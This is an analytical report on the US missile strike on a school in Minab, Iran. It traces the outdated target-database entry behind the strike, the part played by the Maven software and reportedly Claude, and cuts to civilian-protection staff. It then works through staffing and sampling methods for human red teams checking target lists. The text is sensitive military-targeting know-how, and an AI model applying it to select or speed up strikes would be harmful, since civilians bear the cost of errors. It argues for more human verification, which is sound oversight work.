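- Minab's prosecutor gave a final figure of 156 in April, as DeCamp (2026), in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*, reports. It comprised 120 students (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician.
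- Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).
- Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children.

Fox News reports that the Iranian government claimed 168 to 180 deaths in total, so the figure of 168 children may originally have counted all the dead. It also quotes an Iranian-American journalist who doubted the claims, partly because people in the area spoke of 65 dead boys at a girls' school. The prosecutor's later list has more boys than girls, which suggests that the school taught both. Most of the published totals seem to come from Iranian officials, so their rough agreement does little to confirm them. The satellite images and munitions evidence more strongly support the fact that missiles hit a working school.

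### The 2019 note and the ageing database

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) still coded the school as part of the base in February 2026. Officers at US Central Command reportedly used that coding to create the coordinates for the strike without checking whether it was current.

One analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but nobody had linked that tool to the database the military uses to develop targets, and the remarks never reached commanders. The Decoder reports that staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its database entry. Each review may have made the entry look better supported, while the only evidence against it remained in the other tool.

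The military built its target database, MIDB, in the 1980s, and it still depends heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. Target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, so the lapse at Minab was not isolated. MIDB's intended replacement, an automated system called MARS, is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. When questioned, the DIA, which runs both systems, pointed to the thorough work of its analysts.

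Connecting the databases would probably have helped at Minab, but it would not have been necessary. The Decoder cites *New York Times* reporting that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the pitch and painted walls had been visible from space for at least a year. The analysts may have used the image only to fix coordinates, or it may not have been sharp enough to show the markings. Newer imagery alone might not have saved the school if nobody was responsible for checking what the building was used for.

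### Whether staff missed the warnings or ignored them

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg about a warning that did not reach the people choosing targets. According to The New Arab, three sources told CNN that those people did receive warnings, because the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored the alerts for "expediency". The sources also said that analysts could not update all the information before the strikes began.

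Both accounts can be true. The 2019 note described what had changed at the school, but the people who needed the note did not see it. The alerts were about the age of the intelligence, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any alert mentioned a school. If many entries on a list of over a thousand targets triggered the same alert, staff may have come to see it as routine.

Bloomberg reported that some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to flag stale information, which is hard to reconcile with the alerts CNN's sources described. These staff may not have seen the alerts, or the alerts may have appeared in a different program. Public reports do not say which program CNN's sources meant.

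The UN mission instead found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If so, recent information, as well as an old record, helped put the school on the list. A reviewer would then have needed to ask where the intelligence about the commander came from, and whether it referred to this building or to the base in general.

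The remedy depends on which account is right. If the warning never arrived, linking the databases would help more than another layer of review. If staff received an alert and went ahead anyway, linking the databases would mainly give them more alerts to dismiss, and a hold would help more.

### What AI contributed

The wrong label described the building as it was before the wall went up. It therefore predates Project Maven, which began in 2017, so AI did not invent it. Officials told reporters that an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have caused the mistake, according to Just Security.

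Software may still have contributed to the mistake. Bloomberg's sources say staff entered the site into Maven without correcting its classification, and that it came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven had cut much of the work of preparing proposed target lists from hours to minutes. The Pentagon's investigators concluded that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's model Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Accounts of Claude's role conflict, however, and no public evidence shows that it selected the school.

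Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting defects in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but said users' expectations often differ from the contract. The company has since added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target. A later section examines automated checks of this kind.

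Cuts to civilian-protection staff removed one of the human checks that might have caught the error. The Pentagon cut these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten members to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve it in planning. Such reviews were not compulsory but had become routine. Officials told Bloomberg that it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts. However, the team's work includes mapping civilian surroundings, and such a map would probably show a school next to a naval base.

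### The state of the official inquiry

US military investigators thought within days that American forces were probably responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal command investigation, led by a general from outside Central Command. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, told Congress that he was committed to transparency. President Trump, who first blamed Iran, said in July that he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

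Officials involved say the report has been nearly complete for months. In October, however, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest (republished in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). A Pentagon official said only that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, a news summary on the Russian site 72news.ru, *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), still described the causes of the strike as unnamed. The public therefore knows of the inquiry's findings only through unnamed officials, most of whom spoke to one news organisation.

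The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks the report's release. The House deadline is weak because the 30 days do not begin while the Pentagon says the work is unfinished.

Lawyers disagree about how serious the failure was. The UN mission said in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) disputes the mission's analysis. Just Security, writing before the CNN report, judged that the failure to verify broke the law of armed conflict but probably fell short of a war crime under the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, which requires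 intent and knowledge, and that dereliction of duty under US military law was a more realistic charge. Proof that someone dismissed an alert about the age of this entry would strengthen the case for recklessness, but it would not show that the person knew the building was a school.

### Which questions would have exposed the error

The red team's four questions would each have had a useful answer at Minab.

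| Question | What existed before the strike | Access the reviewer needed |
|---|---|---|
| When did someone last confirm the building's use? | A label dating from when the building was part of the base | The entry's history, including the source of its function code |
| What has changed since? | Images showing the wall and entrances by 2017, and the pitch by 2018 | A commercial satellite archive |
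| Who uses each building now? | The school's website and years of other online material | The internet and someone who reads Persian |
| Does any outside source disagree? | The analyst's note from 2019 | An account on the separate intelligence tool |

Only the first and last rows require access to classified systems. A reviewer without the 2019 note could have found the school from public sources, probably in less than a day and possibly in minutes. This weakens any claim that the error was too well hidden to find, and Just Security considers the error hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible.

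Hindsight makes the search look easier than it was. Someone who already knows the building was a school looks straight for the wall and the painted pitch. A reviewer in February had a list of more than a thousand sites, most of them presumably military, and this one adjoined a real naval base. The reviewer would also have had to ask about this particular building, not just the location, because there was a Revolutionary Guards base there.

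### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Just Security compares Minab with the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three Chinese journalists during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. It mentions reports that an outdated map caused the bombing. That July, George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave the House intelligence committee a more complicated official explanation.

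The CIA had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency a few hundred metres from the embassy. An officer had the headquarters' street address but no coordinates, so he estimated its position from the numbering on nearby streets and arrived at the embassy instead. Tenet called this technique severely flawed for the purpose.

Checks against the military's and intelligence agencies' databases should have caught the mistake, but every database still listed the embassy at its old address in another part of the city, which it had left in 1996. American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody had entered its location. Staff who looked for protected sites near the aim point therefore found no embassy there. According to Tenet, nobody who knew what the building was took part in the review. One intelligence officer did suspect that it was not the procurement headquarters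 and telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

In Belgrade, the officer put a real military target in the wrong place, and the databases had the embassy at its old address. In Minab, one outdated classification was enough to cause the mistake. Checking the age of the target's file might have caught the Minab error, but the officer's estimate in Belgrade was recent. A reviewer there would have had to ask how he arrived at the coordinates, or find someone who had been to the address.

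### Counting origins instead of checks

To guard against common-source error, reviewers should count the separate observations that support a claim, rather than the databases, reports or officers that repeat it.

If three databases each had a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular building, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong one time in 1,000 (0.1³). If two of them copied the third, all three would be wrong one time in ten, so the copies would add nothing. If half of each database's errors came from a shared source, all three would be wrong roughly 5% of the time, 50 times as often as independent databases. Reliability engineers make a similar calculation for backup pumps that share a power supply.

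To apply the rule, a reviewer traces each supporting item back through its sources to the person who observed the site or the sensor that recorded it. Items that trace back to the same observation count as one. An item should not count until someone finds its origin.

An observation used to check a record must have a separate origin and must also be capable of showing that the record is wrong. The photograph of covered lorries at the warehouse was independent of the old depot report but could not have shown that the report was wrong. At Minab, a new photograph could have shown whether the site was still military, if it was sharp enough to show the play markings and the analyst was looking for signs of civilian use.

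For most buildings, a reviewer can save time by tracing only the claim about current military use, because that claim decides the building's legal status. If the claim's source is secret, a cleared member of the red team can trace it.

### Shared compounds

Minab also shows the danger of treating a compound as one target. The naval base was a lawful objective, and a single database entry for the whole site might have been reasonable when the base used every building. After the wall went up, the entry should have been split in two. A reviewer can prevent this mistake by asking for the function, current users and date of last observation of each building that forces intend to hit. The reviewer should also check where each building's entrance is, because a door that opens only onto the street, rather than into the base, suggests different occupants.

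A civilian building does not become a military target just because its users have links to the military. The journalist who spoke to Fox News said the Minab school served the children of Revolutionary Guards sailors, but even if she was right, it was still a school. Fighters storing weapons there could have made it a target, but the UN mission found no evidence of military use. A school next to a base also raises the expected civilian harm from an attack on the base, so a reviewer who finds one should tell the staff who estimate collateral damage, even if the school is not on the list.

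Sites with both military and civilian uses are harder to judge. If a militia runs a command post on the ground floor of a block of flats, the building may be a lawful objective, but the families upstairs remain civilians, and planners must include them in the estimate of civilian harm.

### Protected emblems and gaps in the no-strike list

Some protected places display signs. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark medical units and transport, and the blue shield marks cultural property. If an image shows one of these on a nominated building, the reviewer should place a hold at once. The enemy may be misusing the sign, but the officer would need evidence of that to lift the hold. Hospitals can lose their protection if the enemy uses them for harmful acts, though attackers must normally first give a warning and allow reasonable time for the misuse to stop.

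A missing emblem does not prove that a site is military. A hospital is protected because of its medical work, and its staff may have left the roof unmarked or painted a sign too small to see from above. Ordinary schools, homes and bakeries have no comparable emblem in common use, so a reviewer or program that looks only for emblems would miss most civilian objects.

A place can be missing from the no-strike list because nobody entered it, because staff have it at an old address, as with the Belgrade embassy, or because they gave it a military code, as may have happened at Minab. To find these gaps, the reviewer has to check independent lists of schools, clinics, embassies and aid offices for entries close to each nominated site. These lists include education ministry registers, UN agency data and the coordinates that aid organisations send to armed forces. Software can calculate the distances,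 but a person still has to decide whether the school on the register is the building in the picture.

Much of this work needs no special authority. Before an attack, a person can search a street address in the local language, read a school's announcements, check the dates of photographs posted from the site and match a gate or minaret in them to a satellite image. The investigative group Bellingcat used a similar method after the Minab strike to locate where someone had filmed a Tomahawk diving towards the compound.

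Public sources can also be wrong or unavailable. An online map can be as out of date as MIDB, and several websites may have copied the same business listing, in which case they count as one source. An enemy can also invent a clinic online to protect a depot, so reviewers who find a listing should look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as photographs, staff or patients. Internet shutdowns can make a country's websites unreachable just as a war begins.

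Searching can also give away a plan. If officers at one headquarters suddenly looked up dozens of addresses around Iranian naval bases, someone monitoring the traffic might guess that strikes were planned. A command can reduce that risk by collecting maps, registers and images for a whole region in advance and letting reviewers search the copies offline. It would have to update the copies regularly and show reviewers the date each item was collected.

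## How many targets reviewers can examine

Checking one building properly can take a few minutes or most of a day. Whether a red team can check a whole list depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and how much of the work they can do before a war starts. Published target counts need careful reading because "targets" can mean places that forces hit, entries that staff chose or items that software handled.

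### What the published figures count

The best-known figure is the 1,000 targets of the first day of the war with Iran, which Defense One (2026) took from fact sheets and statements by US military units. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, then told a press conference that US forces had struck "more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours", according to Sentinel Assam's *US strikes 1000 Iran targets in Operation Epic Fury*. Both figures are for targets struck. Later accounts describe the figure differently. Just Security writes that the US reportedly "selected" more than 1,000 targets in that time, which suggests that staff chose them that day, though they may have chosen most of them months earlier.

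Central Command's later counts also cover targets struck. Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*, and Gulf News, in *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*, report its totals for the first few days. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) gives about 6,000 for the first 13 days, and the 6 April edition gives more than 13,000. The daily averages in the table are based on the differences between successive totals.

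| Period | Targets struck by the end of it | Average per day within the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Days 2 and 3 | More than 1,700 | 350 |
| Day 4 | About 2,000 | 300 |
| Days 5 to 13 | About 6,000 | 440 |
| Days 14 to 38 | More than 13,000 | 280 |

Over the 38 days the average was about 340 a day, a third of the first day's total.

The figure of 2,000 targets in 96 hours became famous in June 2026, when Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, declared under oath that xAI's chatbot Grok had helped US forces deploy "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets" in that time. C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) explains that he made the statement to support the Justice Department's attempt to have a lawsuit dismissed. The suit concerned a Mississippi power plant, owned by Elon Musk, that supplies the data centres running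 Grok. Stanley therefore had a reason to stress what the software contributed. Central Command had announced nearly the same total in early March. The journalist Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the first day's total "doesn't have to be because of AI".

Stanley's numbers also work out to about one munition per target. The seven detonation points that UN investigators found at Minab suggest a "target" in these counts may often be a single building or launcher rather than a whole site. If so, reviewers would have fewer separate sites to research than the totals suggest, although they would still have to ask who uses each building.

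GZERO Media reports Manson as saying that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, quoted in Manson's book, who credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. These are probably the same claim. Neither account explains whether "processed" includes targets that staff looked at and rejected. The full capacity of 5,000 a day may also never have been used, since US forces never came close to striking that many.

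The highest rate, 1,000 good decisions an hour, is only a goal. Probasco reported in 2024 that army leaders wanted firing units to reach it, counting decisions to dismiss a target. If the 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell shared that work equally and did nothing else, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

The comparison of those 20 people with more than 2,000 in 2003 comes from exercises in which the corps moved from simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. General Michael Kurilla, who then led the corps, judged the developers by how efficient the targeting became. The exercises are good evidence that a small cell can move targets through the system quickly, but they provide little evidence of how well it would notice a school in an old naval compound, because practice targets do not include schools listed by mistake.

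### Seconds and minutes per target

Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, estimated on the Council on Foreign Relations panel *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that a campaign hitting 1,000 targets in a day allows about 70 seconds per decision, but 24 hours divided by 1,000 is about 86 seconds. Either figure applies only if one person approves every target in turn, without a break. Ten officers working in parallel would have over 14 minutes per target, and officers who approved targets in advance could have had much longer. Nobody has published how long the approvals took.

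The review time usually quoted for Lavender is 20 seconds a name. It comes from an unnamed officer's account of his own work in *+972 Magazine*'s 2024 article and is not a measured average. At that speed an officer could review 180 names an hour, with enough time to check that a name or voice belongs to a man but not to find out who else used his phone.

A red team of four, the Pentagon's long-term estimate for each combatant command, would do somewhat better on the first day in Iran. If each member worked a 12-hour shift, they would have 2,880 minutes in total, or 2.9 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. In that time a reviewer could read the function code, look at one image and check its date.

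If a proper challenge takes two hours, challenging a thousand targets in one day would take 2,000 hours of work, or about 167 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. The two-hour figure is an assumption, meant to allow time to date each item, trace the claim of military use to its origin, compare old and new images and look for the current occupants. The table shows how the number of reviewers depends on the time per target.

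| Time per target | Reviewers for 1,000 targets in a day | Reviewers for 340 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 14 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 42 | 15 |
| 2 hours | 167 | 57 |
| 8 hours | 667 | 227 |

These numbers are too low in one respect, because reviewers spend part of a 12-hour shift eating, handing over to the next shift and waiting for replies. If each reviewer has nine useful hours per shift and one day off a week, reviewing 340 targets a day at two hours each would take about 90 people instead of 57.

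These estimates may be too high if several targets share a site, because reviewers could do the research on each site once. If the 1,000 targets were spread over 250 sites, and reviewers spent an hour and a half on each site and half an hour on each building, the total would fall from 2,000 hours to 875, and the number of reviewers from 167 to 73.

The officers who answer objections also need time. If reviewers placed a hold on one target in ten and the validating officer spent 15 minutes on each hold, the first day's list would give that officer 25 hours of work. If a command recruited enough reviewers but left one person to settle the disputes, targets would wait for that person instead.

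### How long targets used to take

Few published estimates exist of the staff time spent on each target. US intelligence agencies get ten working days for vetting, which is how long a headquarters waits for an answer, not how long an analyst works on it. The ten-day period still shows that the established procedure is far slower than the pace in Iran. At 20 targets a batch, 1,000 targets would make 50 batches and require 4,000 votes from the four standard agencies.

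Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in a Bloomberg interview replayed in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. By these rough figures, and assuming a normal working week, labour per target fell from between 6.5 and 13 working days to about 2.4 minutes.

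Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he did not specify which tasks he was counting. A person who spends 2.4 minutes on a target is probably assembling a file from work that others did earlier. In 2003, a two-hour challenge would have added between 2% and 4% to the labour behind each target. If Sankar is even roughly right, the same challenge would now take about 50 times as long as preparing the target. A commander who receives a list in an afternoon and then waits weeks for its review will naturally blame the red team for the delay, even if the reviewers are no slower than before.

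### Checking the list before the war

Reviewers do not have to keep pace with the strikes if they have already done most of the review. This is the best reply to the calculation of 167 reviewers, and the Iran campaign lends it some support. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* reports that Caine described the opening attack as the product of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning and refinement". Air bases, headquarters and missile factories take a long time to build, so reviewers can examine them well before a campaign begins.

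Thorough review is much more feasible in peacetime. If a command stores 10,000 entries and spends two hours on each, the work takes 20,000 hours. Ten analysts, each working about 2,000 hours a year, could finish in a year without overtime or shortcuts. The work would cost little compared with the munitions, and there would be no troops under fire to justify rushing it.

With four analysts the same review would take two and a half years, and with two it would take five. A slower cycle leaves more entries out of date. Suppose again that 3% of listed sites pass to civilian use each year. Even if reviewers covered the whole list every year and caught every change that had happened by then, about 1.5% of entries would be out of date on an average day, because sites would go on changing between reviews. In an opening list of 1,000, 15 entries would be wrong. On the two-and-a-half-year cycle, 37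 would be.

A short second check could find many of those. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that air forces have long planned each day's deliberate sorties over a 72-hour cycle. If reviewers took ten minutes per target to look for changes since the last full review, a list of 1,000 would take 167 hours. Five people could do that in three days, whereas a full review of the same list in one day would take 167 people. The planned red-team posts come closest to being enough for this short check, but only if somebody has already reviewed the list thoroughly.

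The extra lead time helps reviewers handle a peak but does not reduce a steady load, because a new list arrives every day once a campaign is under way. At 340 targets a day, ten-minute checks would occupy five reviewers throughout the campaign.

Minab weakens the case for peacetime review, because staff had nine years and several reviews in which to correct the school's entry and did not. Retired general Jack Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he assumed the target was approved quickly because it was on the standing list. If he is right, the earlier reviews also did harm, because they gave the approving officer a reason not to look again. Ten analysts rereading 10,000 files would do no better, so they would have to spend the two hours for each entry searching for new evidence.

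### What peacetime review leaves uncovered

No review before a war can cover targets that forces find during it. Manson makes this point in the podcast *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), saying that many in Iran would have been moving targets or ones that nobody had chosen beforehand. She adds that language models do not find such targets but speed up the steps that lead to a decision. The Pentagon has not published what share of the 13,000 targets came from the stored list.

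The share of new targets probably rises as a war goes on. Shanahan said that in every US conflict, commanders start asking for more targets after about two weeks of working through the planned list. Software helps staff meet that demand just as the entries that had years of scrutiny are running out. If half of 340 daily targets were new, and each needed two hours, the red team would need 29 reviewers for the new targets alone.

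Many new targets must be reviewed in less than two hours. Shanahan said that approving a target that appears during operations takes less than ten minutes, and that a three-star general usually makes the decision. Adding reviewers does not help, because 29 people cannot read one file 29 times faster than one person can. It helps to have someone in the strike cell who already knows the area, and maps of schools, clinics and aid offices prepared in advance.

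War also speeds up the changes that reviewers look for. A garrison may leave its barracks on the first night because it expects an attack, and families who have lost their homes may move in a week later. A rate of 3% a year might be reasonable for a country at peace but far too low for a city under bombardment, so a file that a reviewer approved in January can be unreliable by March.

Finally, a command can review targets in advance only for the wars it expects. The United States had studied Iran for decades, but a force that has to fight somewhere less studied at short notice will have few targets on its list, know little about the civilian surroundings and be under strong pressure to let software make up for both.

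### Whether speed rules out real review

Some critics conclude that people cannot meaningfully check targets at this pace. Amy McAuliffe, a former senior CIA official, told the same panel that faster targeting makes it harder to uphold principles such as being certain of a target's identity. Manson argues that the ability to verify is quietly eroding. Just Security questions whether operators who must validate hundreds of recommendations under time pressure can exercise independent judgement at all, and notes that the Senate's AI bills do not settle how much time operators need.

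Assessments of civilian harm after strikes face a similar limit. Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues (2024), in *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, another CNA study, found that the Pentagon's usual practice of assessing harm incident by incident cannot feasibly cover all the harm in a high-intensity war. They recommended adding methods that estimate harm across a whole campaign. Target lists differ in that staff can correct an entry before anyone dies, but a command that cannot investigate each of its past strikes will also struggle to investigate each strike it plans.

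The critics' conclusion is too broad, though. A team of 167 is less than a tenth the size of the 2003 targeting cell, and the opening of the Iran campaign involved thousands of personnel. An armed force that wanted two hours of challenge for every fixed target could assign that many people. Finding qualified people is harder. Shanahan thinks that even Central Command probably had too few targeting experts. Training a reviewer to read imagery, weigh intercepts and understand a foreign city takes years, so a command cannot train 160 of them in the week before a war. The critics are right about targets that give a crew only minutes, whatever the size of the staff.

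### Whether freed staff could do the reviewing

Supporters of the software argue that it could ease the shortage, because if 20 people can do what 2,000 did, some of the other 1,980 could look for mistakes. Shanahan said he would love to see targeting staff and analysts get a little time back to review things, but he was no longer sure it would happen because the pressure to do more had become so intense.

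A rough calculation shows why he might doubt it. If gathering data took 97% of analysts' time, as Drew Cukor estimated, software that did all the gathering would give the same number of analysts about 33 times as many hours for analysis. CSIS says the number of targets on the first day in Iran was ten times what was possible before Maven. With a tenfold rise, each target would still get more than three times as much analysis as before. If the fivefold gain from language models then made the rise fiftyfold, each target would get a third less analysis than before.

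These inputs are all rough, since Cukor was speaking off the cuff and no software removes all the gathering. But the calculation shows that software that saves time makes better review possible only while the number of targets grows more slowly than the time saved. The Pentagon has mostly advertised the growth in targets. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Maven and a related data platform had helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He did not mention how much of the saved time went into checking.

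The 1,980 people are also not available to become reviewers. They served in 2003, and many did a kind of job that fewer people do now. To use saved labour for review, a command has to keep the posts, protect them from the next budget cut and retrain the people in them. The cuts to Central Command's civilian-protection team are a discouraging precedent.

### Letting the list grow only as fast as people can challenge it

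A third approach starts from the number of reviewers and limits the list to fit. Four reviewers who take two hours per target can handle 24 a day, so staff would add no more than 24 entries a day to the list of approved targets. A commander who wants 340 a day has to find 57 reviewers. This rule is attractive because it makes the commander who wants speed responsible for providing enough reviewers, and it gives staff a reason to discard weak nominations before they reach the red team. Shanahan questioned boasting about 1,000 targets a day when ten well-chosen ones might be enough.

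Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article for Foreign Policy In Focus, makes a related proposal. He borrows the idea of an error budget from software engineering, where a team whose failures pass an agreed level stops releasing new versions until it has fixed the cause. He wants credible evidence of grave civilian harm to trigger a temporary suspension of the targeting software in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. His rule would take effect after a disaster, whereas a limit based on review capacity would apply before one but would also slow down a list that contained no mistakes.

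That delay is the main objection. Four reviewers would have needed six weeks to examine the 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran. Iran fired missiles and drones at US forces and at cities and energy plants in the Gulf states, so leaving launchers alone for weeks would also have led to deaths, including civilian ones. The legal duty to take feasible precautions allows for such military considerations. A limit is easier to defend for fixed sites, since a factory or a barracks will usually still be there next week, and it would need an exception for weapons about to be fired.

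Commanders could also evade the limit, most simply by halving the time a red team spends on each target. This would double the team's capacity, and nobody outside the headquarters would see the difference. The rule would therefore have to define a completed challenge, for example as one that includes a dated observation of the site's current use and a search of at least one source outside the target database, and count only the entries that meet this standard.

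These objections are much weaker in peacetime, when nobody is waiting for the strike and an unchecked entry can sit in a separate file without endangering anyone. Suppose ten analysts spend all their hours re-examining 10,000 entries every year. If software proposes 2,000 more, the command has to hire two more analysts, remove 2,000 old entries or accept less scrutiny of the whole list. A limit would force it to make that choice openly, years before a commander needs the list.

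Once fighting starts, few commanders would let a lawful and urgent target wait because the red team was busy. They are more likely to let some entries through without a full challenge, so the red team has to choose which ones to use its two hours on.

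## Choosing which targets to examine when there are too many

A red team that can examine only part of a list may want to estimate how many entries are wrong. It then needs a random sample, because entries chosen any other way are a poor guide to the ones nobody examined. If it wants to remove as many wrong entries as it can, it should instead look where errors are most likely. Both aims draw on the same limited review time.

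Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, of which 10 are wrong, and nobody knows which. Assume at first, optimistically, that a reviewer recognises every error in the entries they examine.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose reviewers draw 50 entries at random from a list of 1,000 that contains ten wrong entries. Each wrong entry has a 5% chance of being in the sample. The chance that the sample misses all ten is roughly 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the reviewers have about a 40% chance of drawing at least one.

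The exact formula allows for the fact that reviewers do not draw the same entry twice:

P(at least one error) = 1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

N is the length of the list, D the number of wrong entries, n the number examined, and C(a, b) the number of ways to choose b things from a. The formula divides the number of samples of 50 that contain only correct entries by the number of all possible samples of 50, then subtracts the result from one. Quality engineers use the same calculation, based on the hypergeometric distribution, for a batch of known size. OriginLab's *Algorithm for Acceptance Sampling Analysis*, the documentation of a statistics program, describes it.

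| Entries examined at random | Chance of meeting at least one error | Errors found, on average | Errors left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 65% | 1 | 9 |
| 258 | 95% | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 500 | 99.9% | 5 | 5 |

Doubling the sample from 50 to 100 does not double the chance of finding an error, and the trade magazine Quality Digest gives manufacturers the same warning about inspection. To be 95% sure of finding at least one error, the team has to examine about 260 entries, which takes more than 500 hours at two hours each. It would then know that the list contains errors, but about seven of them would still be there.

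If reviewers examine a random sample of 300 entries from a list of 1,000 and find no errors, the other 700 could still contain several. If the list held 8 errors, the sample would miss all of them 5.7% of the time. If it held 9, the sample would miss all of them 4.0% of the time. By the usual 95% standard, then, up to 8 errors could remain. The rule of three, a rough shortcut, divides three by the number examined, which gives an error rate of up to 1%, or about 7 of the remaining 700. A busy commander will take "no errors in 300 checks" as clearance, even though the list could still lead to eight strikes on the wrong place.

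These calculations assume that reviewers catch every error they see. The *Standard Practice for Acceptance of Evidence*, from the standards body ASTM, describes an estimate from a sample as the result that a full investigation would have given "under the same rules and with the same care". Reviewers will therefore miss the same kinds of errors in a sample that they would miss in a full review. If they recognise only 70% of errors, a random sample of 50 entries has a 30% chance of exposing at least one, and reaching 95% takes about 370 entries. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would then be compatible with 12 errors in the list, some of them in files the reviewers had already passed. A command needs to know its reviewers' catch rate before it relies heavily on a clean result.

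### From one list to everything the system produces

In *Probability as a Basis for Action* (1975), the statistician W. Edwards Deming distinguished enumerative from analytic studies. An enumerative study estimates how many items in a fixed collection belong to some class. An analytic study is a basis for acting on the process that will produce future items. A larger sample can reduce the sampling error of an enumerative study to any level the investigator chooses, but Deming held that nobody can compute the risk of a wrong decision in an analytic study.

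According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), officers had used the system only as an auxiliary tool until about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff then checked a random sample of several hundred of its names and found 90% of them correct, and the army gave sweeping approval for the system's use. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the error rate among the names Lavender was then proposing was probably between 7% and 14%. That is a reasonable estimate for one list, provided the staff checked the names against good evidence, but the approval reportedly extended beyond that list.

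The officers also said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days when they ran short of targets, and that a broader definition of "Hamas operative" sometimes included police and civil defence workers. A sample drawn above the old threshold cannot be used to estimate the error rate for names below it. The IDF disputes the officers' account. Ynetnews, relaying *The Guardian*, describes the sampling and approval the same way, but *The Guardian* also relied on six officers, quite possibly the same six.

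### When one error sends the whole batch back

In acceptance sampling, an industrial procedure, an inspector tests items drawn at random from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the results. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, part of a handbook from the US standards institute, traces its use by the US military to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have used them all up, but testing none risked failures in battle. NIST stresses that the purpose is to decide whether a batch is likely to be acceptable, not to estimate its quality.

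Under the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916* (1996), a batch is acceptable only if the random sample contains no faulty unit. The weapons maker General Dynamics OTS applies the same rule to its suppliers in *Generic Req for Statistically Valid Sampling* (2022), and requires them to inspect every item in a rejected batch before release. A sample with 30 bad parts in 300 would have failed under either rule.

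For target lists, a batch should consist of nominations that could be wrong for the same reason, such as one system's output at one setting or every nomination that depends on one signature. One wrong entry in the sample would put the whole batch on hold until staff had verified each entry separately, or until the developers had fixed the fault and the software had produced a new set.

The red team's chance of catching errors depends heavily on how it defines the batch. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 invented targets come from one phone-habit signature, and that group contains 8 of the 10 errors. A random sample of 50 from the whole list has a 40% chance of including an error, while a random sample of 50 from that group has a 90% chance. If the group's sample fails, the team holds 200 entries instead of 1,000 and has 150 more files to review. Because the team doesn't know beforehand which group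 is bad, it would have to sample them all. Checking 50 targets from each of five groups of 200 would take 250 checks, about as much work as the sample of 258, but a failed sample would also show the team which signature to distrust.

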